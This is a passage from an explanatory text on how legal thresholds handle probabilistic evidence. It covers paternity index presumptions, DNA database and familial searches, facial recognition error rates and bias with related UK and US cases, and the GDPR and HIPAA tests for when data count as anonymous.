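With the prior fixed at 0.5, the odds of paternity equal the index, so a 99% probability corresponds to an index of 99. The Act's two conditions therefore give different results only for an index between 99 and 100. The drafters included both because accrediting bodies required laboratories to report both. They also considered 95%, 99.9% and 99.99%, but chose 99% because it matched laboratory practice and the most common state rule, and because degraded samples in inheritance cases might not reach a higher figure.

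### Why the law fixes the prior

A percentage cutoff is incomplete without a stated prior. Reaching a 99% probability of paternity takes a paternity index of 99 if the prior is 0.5, and an index of 891 if it is 0.1. New York's legislators left the prior out, so Judge George Jurow had to supply it in the New York Family Court case *In re M. v. Marvin S.* (1997). DNA tests gave Marvin S. an index of 49,111, which the laboratory reported as 99.99%. He had a low sperm count, and his expert argued that the prior should be about 1 in 10,000, which lowers the probability to 83%.

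Jurow held that the legislators must have meant a prior of 0.5, because laboratories across the country already used that figure and a laboratory has neither knowledge of the parties' relationship nor expertise in judging it. He also had good reason to fault the expert for adjusting the prior for fertility alone, since Marvin S. admitted having sex with the mother around the time of conception and there was no evidence of another partner. He was less convincing in accepting that the probability of paternity stays above 99% for priors "close to zero", since with this index it does so only down to a prior of about 1 in 500.

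Fixing the prior probability of paternity makes the trigger a cutoff on the strength of the test result alone. The same result then has the same legal effect whichever laboratory reports it, and the presumption applies without any argument about the mother's credibility.

### What rebuts the presumption

Under both versions of the Act, the man can rebut the presumption only with other genetic testing that excludes him or identifies another man as a possible father. A vasectomy or an alibi is not enough by itself. He is entitled to a second test on request, but he must pay for it in advance if the first one identified him. Federal law also entitles him to a second test when a state agency ordered the first.

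Taking and analyzing a new sample will usually expose a swapped tube. Testing additional sites makes a coincidental match less likely. The blood tests in *Plemel* would have cleared 39 out of 40 falsely accused men. If a second set of tests, on independent traits, were just as good, together they would clear all but 1 in 1,600.

Close relatives are harder to tell apart, as in criminal cases. The father's brother has at least a one-in-two chance of carrying the required allele at any given site. If the tests identify more than one man, the court must order all of them to take further tests. For identical twins, the Act lets the judge use non-genetic evidence.

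### Objections to a prior of one half

Ira Ellman and David Kaye criticised the convention of using a 0.5 prior in *Probabilities and Proof* (1979), before DNA testing. They pointed out that this prior gives any man the tests fail to exclude a probability of paternity above 50%, which is enough to win an ordinary civil case. In the Kentucky Supreme Court's *Alfred Ivey Jr. v. Commonwealth of Kentucky* (2016), Justice Noble agreed that 0.5 is not neutral. If more than two men could have fathered the child and nothing distinguishes them, each man's prior is below 0.5.

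In an example Noble borrowed from Kaye, a man has a paternity index of 178, but a vasectomy has left him a one-in-a-million chance of fathering a child. The standard calculation gives a 99.44% probability that he is the father. Using the one-in-a-million chance as the prior gives about 1 in 5,600. Similar cases have reached courts in Louisiana and North Carolina, with reported probabilities of 99.91% and 95.98% for men who had had successful vasectomies.

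A common defence of the 0.5 prior is that it favours the man, since studies from Poland and New York suggest that 60% to 70% of mothers' accusations are correct. The Oregon court cited these studies but thought them irrelevant, because a trial is meant to find out whether the particular accusation is correct. That is a fair objection to a judge or expert who uses the average to decide one case. It is weaker against a legislature, which must write one rule for every case and has good reason to start from the base rate.

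Better testing has done more to reduce the dispute over the prior. Alfred Ivey's paternity index was 11.9 million, and the expert told the jury that even a 1% prior would leave the probability of paternity above 99.99%. The court upheld the conviction but noted that a 0.5 prior is absurd for a result that barely reaches the 100-to-1 minimum.

Judges have been more willing to accept a fixed prior of 0.5 in civil cases. Justice Cooper, concurring in Kentucky's *Butcher v. Commonwealth* (2002), observed that most men in support cases admit having had sex with the mother, whereas a man on trial for rape usually denies it. In *State v. Skipper* (1994), the Connecticut Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the jury had heard a probability of paternity of 99.97% based on that prior. The court reasoned that the presumption of innocence would require a prior of zero, which no test could raise.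 In *People v. Gonis* (2018), the Illinois Appellate Court replied that a zero prior treats guilt as impossible, which is more than the presumption of innocence demands. The Illinois court seems right about zero, but that does not make 0.5 correct, and the court declined to decide whether 0.5 is neutral.

Oregon barred experts from presenting any single figure as "the" probability of paternity. If asked, the expert must calculate it for priors from 0 to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. Massachusetts judges rejected such a chart as too complicated. In Connecticut civil cases, under the 2011 General Statutes, the 99% presumption applies only if the petitioner has also presented evidence of intercourse during the period of conception, which gives the court some reason to start with a prior of one half.

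### Searching a database

A database search starts without a suspect, unlike a paternity case, where someone has named the man before he takes the test. CODIS, the FBI's Combined DNA Index System, compares profiles from crime scenes with those of convicted offenders and, in many states, people under arrest. The *CODIS Policy Manual* (2025) from Oklahoma's state investigation bureau (OSBI) lists 20 core DNA sites. An offender's profile normally covers all of them, but crime scene samples are often incomplete. National rules therefore allow a crime scene profile with at least eight of the 13 original core sites, if no more than about 1 person in 10 million would match it.

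The national database holds more than 20 million offender and arrestee profiles. If the true source is not among them, the expected number of coincidental matches is

match probability × number of profiles

For a profile at the minimum rarity, the expected number is 20 million/10 million, or 2. A complete 20-site profile might have a match probability of 1 in a quintillion, which makes the expected number 1 in 50 billion.

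Even a small chance of a coincidental match per search adds up over many searches. In 1999 British police charged Raymond Easton with a burglary in Bolton after his DNA profile matched the crime-scene profile at six sites. The match probability was 1 in 37 million and the national database held roughly 700,000 profiles, so one search had about a 2% chance of producing a coincidental match, and police were running thousands of searches. Easton had advanced Parkinson's disease and lived some 200 miles away. His lawyer pressed for a test at ten sites, and it excluded him.

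### The dispute over the correction

In 1996 the National Research Council's second committee on DNA recommended that, when police find a suspect by searching a DNA database, experts multiply the match probability by the size of the database before giving it to a jury. The statisticians David Balding and Peter Donnelly objected that this adjustment goes in the wrong direction. A search that finds one match also eliminates everyone else in the database, so the case against the person who matched is slightly stronger than if police had tested only him.

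The 2008 trial of John Puckett in San Francisco, for a murder committed in 1972, shows how much the two approaches differ. A degraded sample gave a match probability of 1 in 1.1 million, and California had searched about 338,000 profiles. Multiplying the probability by the number of profiles gives 0.31, or roughly 1 in 3. The jury heard only the 1 in 1.1 million figure and convicted him.

Suppose that 2 million men, including those in the database, could have been the killer and that all were equally likely before the search. With N possible sources, n profiles searched and match probability p, the probability that the only man who matched is the source is

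1 / (1 + (N − n) × p)

This gives a probability of about 40% that Puckett was the source. If police had tested him alone, it would be about 35%. Balding and Donnelly are therefore right about this probability. The committee's figure instead measures how often a search like this one would produce a match when the killer is not in the database. That is useful for designing a search policy, but it is a poor summary of the evidence against one man.

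A database hit is risky because the prior probability is low for a man picked out of 338,000 profiles. Applying the paternity statute's prior of 0.5 to Puckett would give a probability above 99.999% instead of 40%. In *People v. Nelson* (2008), the California Supreme Court allowed prosecutors to use the uncorrected match probability after a database search. The 1992 committee had proposed searching on some sites and presenting statistics only for others, which avoids the problem but discards evidence.

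### Confirming a hit

Laboratories treat a hit as a lead. North Carolina's *Procedure for CODIS DNA Casework* (2018) calls it a "candidate match", and a qualified scientist must verify that the two profiles could come from the same person. The FBI stores no names in the national index, so analysts at the two laboratories contact each other to confirm the match. The North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Procedure for CODIS Hits* (2021) also requires confirmatory analysis. Once the laboratory releases the name, police usually use the hit to get a warrant for a fresh sample from the suspect, and the comparison with that sample becomes the evidence at trial.

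A fresh sample from the suspect reveals a mislabelled database entry, but not an error that the second test would repeat. A man who matches by coincidence will match again at the same sites, as Easton would have at his original six. A fresh sample also would not have helped Adam Scott, who was held in custody after a laboratory contaminated the crime sample with his DNA. It would have matched the contaminated sample, so only a new test of the original swab could have shown the mistake.

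### Familial searching

Some jurisdictions also search for profiles that resemble the crime scene sample without matching it. The Congressional Research Service's *DNA Testing in Criminal Justice* (2016) describes familial searching as using offenders' profiles to identify relatives who might have committed the crime. Software scores and ranks the profiles by how much more likely the crime scene sample would be if it came from the offender's parent, child or brother than if it came from a stranger. A high score is much weaker evidence than a full match. If 1 unrelated person in 10,000 scores highly, a database of a million profiles produces about 100 false candidates.

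Laboratories reduce the list by testing the Y chromosome, which a father passes to his sons almost unchanged. If 1 unrelated man in 1,000 shares the crime sample's Y profile, the expected number of false candidates falls from 100 to 0.1. The test works only for male relatives in the same paternal line. North Carolina's rule for confirming familial hits calls for testing the ordinary sites or, if possible, the Y sites.

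Familial searches face stricter conditions because a false lead can cause police to investigate people who have never given a DNA sample, only because a relative did. California's policy, adopted in 2008, limits these searches to serious violent crimes where other leads have run out, and a committee reviews the result before investigators receive a name. New York's rules also limit them to listed serious crimes and generally require that ordinary investigation has failed first. The state's highest court upheld those rules in 2023. Maryland and the District of Columbia forbid familial searches of their databases, and the FBI does not run them in the national index.

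The U.S. Department of Justice applied the same approach to genealogy websites in a 2019 interim policy. Investigators may use a distant cousin's profile to build a family tree and find a suspect, but they may not arrest anyone on that association alone. A laboratory must first compare the suspect's own DNA directly with the crime scene profile.

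## Facial recognition matches and error rates

Face recognition software measures how alike two photos are, and whoever runs it decides how alike they must be to count as a match, whereas a DNA database search compares fixed sites that either match or don't. Police use face recognition in two main ways. In a live search, the software compares the face of everyone who passes a street camera with a watchlist of people the police want to find. In a retrospective search, an officer submits a still image, such as a frame from a shop's security camera, and the software looks for the same person in a database of custody or licence photos.

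### From two faces to a score

Facial recognition software finds the face in an image, and a neural network turns the face into a template, a list of several hundred numbers. Engineers train the network on many photos of the same people so that two photos of one person produce similar lists. A common way to compare two templates is to scale them to the same length, multiply them number by number and add up the products. With templates of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) give 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, a close match, while (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) give 0.

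Facial recognition software gives a pair of photos a similarity score. A score of 0.64 does not mean there is a 64% chance that the photos show the same person. Vendors also use different scales, so a threshold of 0.64 in one program may be stricter than a threshold of 0.8 in another.

Facial recognition software reports a match when the similarity score for two images exceeds a threshold set by the operator. Bad light or ten years of ageing can lower the score for two images of the same person below the threshold, and a family resemblance can raise the score for two different people above it. Raising the threshold therefore produces fewer false positives and more false negatives.

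### Searching a long list

Let f be the chance that two different people score above the threshold. Someone who is not on a watchlist of N faces avoids a false match only if all N comparisons come out right, which has probability (1 − f)^N. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^N

With f at one in a million, the chance rises with the list as follows:

| Faces on the list | Chance of a false match |
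|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |

As long as the chance of a false match with each person on the list is small, a list ten times as long produces about ten times as many false matches. An operator who wants a longer list without more false matches has to raise the match threshold, and the system then misses more of the people on the list.

The formula assumes f is the same for everyone and the comparisons are independent. In practice, some faces resemble many others, and strangers who look alike usually share a sex, ethnicity and age group, so the list's make-up matters as well as its length. Some vendors adjust their scores to keep the false match rate steady as the list grows.

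In many retrospective searches, the operator sets no similarity threshold, and the software returns the few highest-scoring candidates even if their scores are low. If the person isn't in the database, all of those candidates are false matches.

### Measured error rates

NIST, the US standards agency that reviewed DNA mixture methods, also runs a continuing test of face recognition programs. In its one-to-many test, programs search for people among as many as 12 million mugshots. The best program failed to find the right person in 4% of searches in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018. By 2025 the best programs missed about 0.1%, at thresholds that produced a false match in 0.3% of searches for people not in the database. With 12 million mugshots per search, that works out to about one false match in 4 billion comparisons. Error rates are much higher on poorer images.

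A test closer to police work is Mansfield's *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study* (2023), which evaluated the NeoFace software used by London's Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. In summer 2022, about 400 volunteers walked past the cameras during five real deployments in London and Cardiff. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK measurement institute where Mansfield works, then ran the video against a list of 178,000 custody photos, with and without the volunteers' photos added. Each version of the list gave about 4,000 chances to recognise someone.

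| Threshold | Listed people recognised | False matches, 178,000 photos | Estimate for 10,000 photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 94% | 1.15% | 0.065% |
| 0.58 | 88% | 0.48% | 0.027% |
| 0.60 | 85% | 0.25% | 0.014% |
| 0.62 | 82% | 0.05% | under 0.004% |
| 0.64 | 79% | 0 | under 0.004% |

With looser settings for detecting faces, the correct match rate at a threshold of 0.60 became 89% and the false match rate 0.017%, or one false match for every 6,000 people who pass. The absence of false matches at 0.64 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.075% on the long list, which scales down to the 0.004% in the table for 10,000 photos. Like the firearms examiners' 45 comparisons without a mistake, it does not show that the error rate is zero.

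The recognition rates are probably optimistic because NPL photographed the volunteers within a day or two of their walks. The false matches were concentrated in a few people. Seven volunteers accounted for twelve false matches at 0.60, and in a parallel test with still photos, one volunteer scored above 0.60 against five different strangers. A pair of identical twins scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other, the usual range for two photos of the same person, so no threshold could separate them without discarding genuine matches.

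### Errors per scan and errors per alert

A false match rate of 0.017% is a rate per face scanned. For a person whom officers have stopped, the relevant figure is the share of alerts that are wrong, which depends on the base rate, the proportion of wanted people in the crowd. If 100,000 people walk past a camera with NPL's error rates at the 0.60 threshold, about 17 trigger a false alert. If 10 wanted people are in the crowd, the software recognises about 9 of them, and roughly two alerts in three are wrong. If there are 1,000, it recognises 890, and about 2% of alerts are wrong.

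Confusion between errors per face scanned and errors per alert drove a dispute over the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition trials of 2016 to 2019. The software made an error about once in every 1,000 faces scanned. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex, who observed six of the trials, reported in 2019 that only 8 of 42 alerts proved correct. Both figures can be true because most scanned faces trigger no alert.

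The Metropolitan Police's more recent record is much better. According to its evidence in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (2026), 2.1% of its alerts between January and 10 September 2024 were false, and there was one false alert for every 33,435 faces scanned. Those figures imply about one alert, true or false, for every 700 faces. None of the 453 alerts from 11 September to the end of December was false. At the earlier rate nine or ten would have been, so luck is an unlikely explanation. In July 2024 the force had raised its threshold from 0.60 to 0.62 and then to 0.64. It counted 12 false alerts between 1 January and 10 October 2025. The campaign group Big Brother Watch says the force scanned 4.2 million faces that year.

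The table suggests that the higher threshold made the software miss more listed people. With the same detection settings, it recognised 85% of them at 0.60 and 79% at 0.64. The force can't measure this effect on the street because it doesn't know how many wanted people walked past unnoticed.

### Differences by sex and ethnicity

In 2019 NIST tested 189 programs and found that false matches were often far more common for some groups than others. In one-to-many searches of US mugshots, Black women had the highest false match rates, although a few programs showed no measurable difference between groups.

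NPL's live test was less conclusive. At a threshold of 0.60, none of the seven falsely matched volunteers was White, although White volunteers accounted for 45% of the passes. Mansfield found no statistically significant imbalance. But if every pass had carried the same risk, the chance that all seven would be non-White was 0.55^7, or about 1.5%. All seven were also aged 21 to 30, a group that made up about a quarter of the passes, and the chance of that under the same assumption is below 1 in 10,000. These calculations are rough and were made after seeing the result, but they make it hard to treat the test as evidence of equal risk. At 0.56 the imbalance was clear. Of the 33 people falsely matched, 22 were Black, 8 Asian and 3 White. NPL advised police to use 0.60 or above.

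The software recognised Black women 83% of the time and everyone else 90% of the time. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if the groups did not really differ, was 0.051, just above NPL's significance limit of 0.05.

The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts in the year to September 2025, eight of them for Black people. The laboratory saw the same pattern at lower thresholds, though ten is a small number and the crowds at those locations may not resemble London as a whole.

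The gaps are much wider in the software behind the Police National Database, which British forces use for retrospective searches. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested this software with 3,914 searches for people who were not in a database of about 180,000 custody photos. The table shows how often each group's searches returned a false match, and how often searches for people who were in the database succeeded.

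| Threshold | Correct match found | False match, all | Black women | Black men | Asian people | White people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 18.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 43.7% | 11.6% |

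Raising the threshold to 0.90 removes the false matches but creates a gap between racial groups in correct matches. At that setting, the software found 98% of the Asian volunteers, 91% of the White volunteers and 87% of the Black volunteers.

A false match in a retrospective search harms the person whose custody photo comes up, who may become a suspect, so the risk falls on people who have been arrested before. The real database holds some 19 million photos, far more than the test database. If errors grew with database size according to the formula, a threshold of 0.80 would return a false candidate in more than 90% of searches for people who aren't in the database. That is an overestimate, because the errors cluster in a few people, but the test error rates are clearly too low for the real database.

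In December 2025 the Guardian and Liberty Investigates reported that police chiefs had raised the database's threshold in 2024 after learning of the bias. The change cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. The chiefs reversed it a month later because forces complained of losing leads. The percentages don't show how many of the lost matches were correct and how many were false.

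The Home Office defends the system by pointing to human review. It responded to the test results by saying that training and operational practice protect the public from the bias, and it asked the police inspectorate to check this. It also promises that trained operators, not the algorithm, will make every decision in its new national matching service.

### Bridges and Thompson

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged South Wales Police after passing its cameras in 2017 and 2018. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal ruled against the force, mainly for two reasons. Its policies left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to place the cameras. The force had also breached its equality duty by never trying to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The vendor withheld its training data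 for commercial reasons, but the court held that this did not excuse the force from checking.

The equality duty concerns process, so a police force breaches it by failing to check whether its software is biased. The court did not find that the software was biased, and it set no maximum error rate. South Wales Police had argued that officers reviewed each match before acting. The court accepted that this was an important safeguard but said that people also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces.

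The second major challenge came from Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch. In February 2024 a camera near London Bridge matched Thompson with his brother, who was on the watchlist. The officers doubted he was the wanted man but questioned him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. The force later paid him a settlement.

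By the time the case reached court, it concerned only the force's revised policy of September 2024. On 21 April 2026 the High Court upheld that policy. Holgate and Farbey found that its rules on who, where and why were clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions, unlike those in *Bridges*.

The policy deals with uncertainty mostly by limiting what an alert can lead to. Trained officers compare the images and decide whether the match is viable. They are not supposed to stop someone automatically, though the policy generally expects them to approach the person. An alert alone is not normally enough for an arrest, a search or a detention. The judges recorded the threshold and its increases but did not rest their decision on the number. The lower court in *Bridges* had already said the law did not need to specify such settings. The force therefore chooses the cutoff, which largely determines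 how many innocent people the police approach.

The judges heard little about accuracy. They did not see the text of NPL's 2023 study and relied on a senior officer's statement that it found no statistically significant differences by race or sex. That finding held at thresholds of 0.60 and above, but not at 0.56. The claimants did not dispute the officer's statement, and did not argue that using the cameras was disproportionate or that the force had breached its equality duty. The judges described the argument about race discrimination as "no more than faintly asserted".

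The ruling therefore decides that the policy is clear enough to count as law, but not whether the error rates are acceptable or whether the resulting arrests justify scanning millions of people. William Page reported on the media law blog Inforrm in May 2026 that Thompson intended to appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money for the appeal.

### How well people check a match

Human review helps only if people can tell when the software is wrong, and experiments suggest that most people are bad at matching unfamiliar faces. In a 2014 study, David White and colleagues asked Australian passport officers to compare a person standing in front of them with a photo. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else, and did no better than students.

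Checking a facial recognition search result is hard because the software has already picked out the most similar faces in the database. White and colleagues tested this in 2015 by showing people a photo along with eight candidates the software had selected. Participants were wrong about half the time, and passport staff who did this work daily were no more accurate than untrained students. Specialist facial examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate, which suggests that training can help, although the passport staff's ordinary training had not.

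Knowing the software's result also affects the reviewer. When John Howard, Laura Rabbitt and Yevgeniy Sirotin (2020) told volunteers the computer's result for each pair of faces, the volunteers' own judgements shifted towards it.

In the London deployments that Fussey and Murray observed, operators rejected 16 of the 42 alerts as not credible and accepted 26. Officers managed to stop 22 of those 26 people, and 14 of the 22 were the wrong person. The review filtered out some errors, but nearly two thirds of the stops were still mistaken. The software has improved greatly since then, so fewer false alerts reach reviewers, but this doesn't show that reviewers have become better at spotting the ones that remain.

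A second reviewer looks at the same two photos as the first, so what misleads one will often mislead the other. If each wrongly accepts 14% of false matches, both will accept about 2% if their errors are independent, but 7% if the second repeats half of the first one's mistakes. Unlike a fresh DNA sample from the suspect, a second review of the photos adds no new evidence.

Jonathon Phillips and colleagues (2018) found that, on difficult pairs of photos, combining one forensic examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's score was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. People and software tend to make different mistakes, so a combination works best if the examiner judges the photos before seeing the software's answer. In police searches, the examiner usually sees the software's answer first.

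### Rules that require more than a match

Under the EU's AI Act, an organisation that uses a remote biometric identification system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for police, border and asylum work where they consider it disproportionate, which could exempt many of the searches with the most serious consequences. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for this class of system to 2 December 2027.

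Detroit's police accepted a stricter rule after arresting Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A search using a blurry security image had produced his old driving licence photo. Detectives put the photo in a line-up and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video. She picked Williams, and he spent about 30 hours in custody.

Under the June 2024 settlement, the city paid Williams $300,000. Its police may no longer arrest anyone on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They first need independent evidence linking the person to the crime. Such a line-up is weak evidence because the software searches for people who look like the culprit, so a witness who then picks the look-alike has mostly confirmed the resemblance. The city also agreed to review its cases back to 2017.

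In 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking after a false facial recognition match. She was eight months pregnant, but the woman in the security footage was not pregnant. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026), counted at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors. The true number is probably higher, because suspects often never learn that their case began with a face recognition search.

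In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), a New Jersey appeal court ordered prosecutors to disclose information they had refused to share about a facial recognition match, even though they did not plan to use the match at trial. After a shop robbery, state investigators searched for the robber's face and found no match. New York police then ran the image through their own system and named Francisco Arteaga as a possible match, and two witnesses picked him from photos. The court required prosecutors to disclose the identity of the software, its error rates, the analyst's qualifications, any edits to the image and the list of other candidates. It reasoned that the defence needed this material to challenge the investigation and to argue that someone else was the robber. The error rates would help with the first argument, and the candidate list could help with the second because it might include another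 person with a similar score whose photo the witnesses never saw.

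## When data count as anonymous

Police use DNA and face matching to identify the person behind a sample or photo. Privacy law depends on how likely that kind of matching is to work on ordinary records. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about an identified or identifiable person and does not cover anonymous information. A hospital that shares patient records needs a legal ground and has to tell the patients. If it first removes so much detail that nobody can tell whose records they are, it can publish them freely. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining de-identification*, therefore describes the purpose of removing the detail as legal rather than technical.

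The probability that someone can be identified from a record depends on who is trying to identify them. A stranger could not identify a 43-year-old woman from a record that she broke her wrist in March, but her sister may recognise her at once.

### Means reasonably likely to be used

Under the GDPR's preamble, courts and regulators should consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify the person, by the holder of the data or by someone else, given the cost and time required and the technology available, but the preamble sets no cutoff for that likelihood.

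The EU's highest court, the CJEU, gave the test its present shape in *Patrick Breyer v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2016), decided under the GDPR's predecessor. Breyer, a German politician, wanted to stop the federal government from storing the IP addresses of people who visited its websites. An IP address is the number a computer uses on the internet, and Breyer's changed with every connection. The government's logs showed the address, the time and the page visited. Only his internet provider knew which customer had that address at that moment.

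German lawyers disagreed about whether such an address was personal data in the government's hands. Under an "objective" criterion it was, because somebody could link it to a person. Under a "relative" criterion, it was personal data only if the government itself could make the link without disproportionate effort. The CJEU took a position between the two. One party need not hold all the identifying information, but the holder of the address must have a realistic way to get the rest. A means of identification does not count if the law prohibits it or if it takes so much time, cost and labour that the risk of identification "appears in reality to be insignificant" (quoted by the law firm Keller and Heckman, 2025). German law generally stopped the provider from giving the government a customer's name, but after a cyberattack the government could ask the authorities to obtain it. That legal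 channel made the addresses personal data.

### Coded data and EDPS v SRB

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, wound up Spain's Banco Popular and then asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors whether they should receive compensation. According to the judgment, as reproduced by Lexploria, the SRB passed 1,104 of their comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Each comment carried a code instead of a name, and only the SRB could link the codes to the names. Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy notice had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, found a breach, but a lower EU court annulled that finding in 2023.

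According to *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its ruling of 4 September, coding may prevent everyone but the original holder from identifying the people concerned, and the data are then not personal for those others. The same 1,104 comments could therefore be personal data at the SRB and anonymous at Deloitte. The court rejected the EDPS's argument on appeal that coded data are always personal as long as someone holds the key.

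The SRB still lost on the duty to inform. That duty arises when an organisation collects the data, so the court judged identifiability at that moment and from the SRB's position. The SRB therefore had to tell people that Deloitte would receive their data, whether or not Deloitte could identify them. The law blog Inside Privacy concludes that the ruling helps recipients of coded data but changes little for the organisations that send the data.

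Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads the judgment as making the status of data depend on who holds them. EDRi's *When data relate to us* argues that the judgment requires an objective assessment of what anyone could reasonably do with the information. Chiara's reading fits the court's words better. EDRi, a digital rights group, worries that companies will call data anonymous simply by saying that they cannot identify anyone. Existing case law partly addresses this worry, because data become personal for a holder who is reasonably likely to pass them to someone who can identify the people concerned.

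In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of the relative approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the test would be whether a specific organisation can identify the person with the means it is likely to use. The proposal is in a different part of the Digital Omnibus package from the AI Act amendments, which are already in force. In a joint statement, *Digital Omnibus*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor urged lawmakers to reject the new definition, arguing that it went well beyond the case law.

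White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that the position member states agreed in the Council in October 2026 keeps the existing definition. Negotiations on the final text can begin only once the European Parliament has settled its own position, which it had not done when the Council announced its agreement. In the meantime, *Breyer* and the SRB ruling govern.

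### What regulators take "insignificant" to mean

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which was open for comment until 30 October, sets out three tests. No combination of details in the data should be unique to one person, and nobody should be able to link a record to the same person's record elsewhere or infer something meaningful about a particular person from the data. Data that pass all three tests are anonymous, while data that fail any of them need further analysis.

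Totals and averages can also fail to be anonymous. In one of the draft's examples, a company publishes that its engineers earn €550,000 a year between them. An internal report shows that there are six engineers, and that five of them make up a team costing €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

The EDPB's draft presumes that people obey the law, so an illegal method of identification normally doesn't count when deciding whether data are anonymous. Evidence can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that nobody enforces the prohibition or that people have already broken it in similar situations. A contractual promise is weaker than a legal prohibition and can only supplement technical protection. The EDPB also cautions against relying on an attacker's lack of motive, since motives change and people sometimes identify others by accident.

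An assessor who considers each holder separately may not know what some holder is capable of, and may wrongly call the data anonymous. An organisation can avoid this by assuming that every known technique and every extra dataset is available to everyone, but it will then sometimes treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB presents this as a voluntary way of choosing which error to risk. Using a guard band in measurement involves a similar choice.

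The EDPB itself has had difficulty following the contract rule. Under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on dominant platforms, Google must share anonymised search data with rival search engines. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB's Google search data letter clashes with its own guidance, lawyer says*, reports that the board called the click data highly unique but accepted protection that relied partly on contracts. The board's chair, Talus (2026), noted in comments to the Commission that the measures might not be enough in other settings.

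### The two HIPAA routes

The US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) gives hospitals and insurers a choice between a rule and a standard for de-identifying data. The rule, called "safe harbor", requires them to remove 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers, email addresses, record numbers, full-face photos and every date except the year. They must group ages over 89 into a single category. They may keep only the first three digits of a ZIP code, and only where the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 people. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone.

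The other route lets a statistical expert certify that the risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone is "very small", and requires the expert to document the method. The US health department has declined to define "very small" numerically.

Safe harbor is cheap and predictable, but it removes the exact dates that a researcher tracking an epidemic needs and leaves in place details not on its list, such as a rare diagnosis or an unusual series of hospital visits. An expert can keep the dates and blur something else instead. But two competent experts may disagree about the same file, and the hospital chooses and pays the expert.

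### Eleven look-alike records

Practice has filled the gap with numbers. Statisticians group records that look the same on the details an outsider might know, such as age band, sex and region. If a neighbour knows that you are in the file and 11 records fit you, the chance of picking yours is

1/11 ≈ 0.09

In 2016 the European Medicines Agency set 0.09, or about one in 11, as the maximum risk of re-identifying a patient from the clinical trial reports it publishes, and Health Canada uses the same figure. The agency that runs Medicare, the US insurance scheme for older people, does not publish counts of 1 to 10 patients, so the smallest group it reports is 11. Other data holders accept groups of five, which is a risk of 0.2, or even groups of three. Nobody derived the threshold of 11 from a measurement of harm, and it persists mostly because respected agencies already use it.

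The 0.09 is the chance that a neighbour who knows you are in the file can pick out your record from the 11 that fit your description. If 1,100 people in the country fit that description and the neighbour doesn't know which of them joined the trial, the chance that a given record is yours is about 1 in 1,100. The figure can also greatly understate the risk to your privacy. If all 11 records show the same diagnosis, the neighbour learns yours for certain without finding your record.

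The result also depends on whether the cutoff applies to the average record or the riskiest one. Suppose a file has 1,000 records, of which 990 fall into ten groups of 99 and the other 10 are unique. The average risk is the number of groups divided by the number of records, or 20/1,000 = 0.02. This is below the 0.09 cutoff, even though ten people each have a risk of 1. The file would fail under the EDPB's draft, which requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the file.

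Some analysts also multiply the risk of re-identification by the chance that anyone attempts it. Khaled El Emam, a Canadian specialist in health data, is the best-known advocate of this approach. For a group of three matching records and a 20% chance of an attempt, the result is 0.33 × 0.2, or about 0.07, and the file passes. This is reasonable in principle for a file protected by a contract and a password, but the 20% is usually a judgement about motive, of a kind the EDPB distrusts.

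### The motivated intruder

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office tests whether data are anonymous by asking whether a "motivated intruder" could identify someone in them. The test assumes the intruder's motive instead of estimating it. The intruder starts with no prior knowledge but is reasonably competent, uses the internet, libraries and public records, and may ask people who might know more. The test also assumes that the intruder has no hacking skills and does not commit burglary. An organisation can run the test by asking someone to play the intruder.

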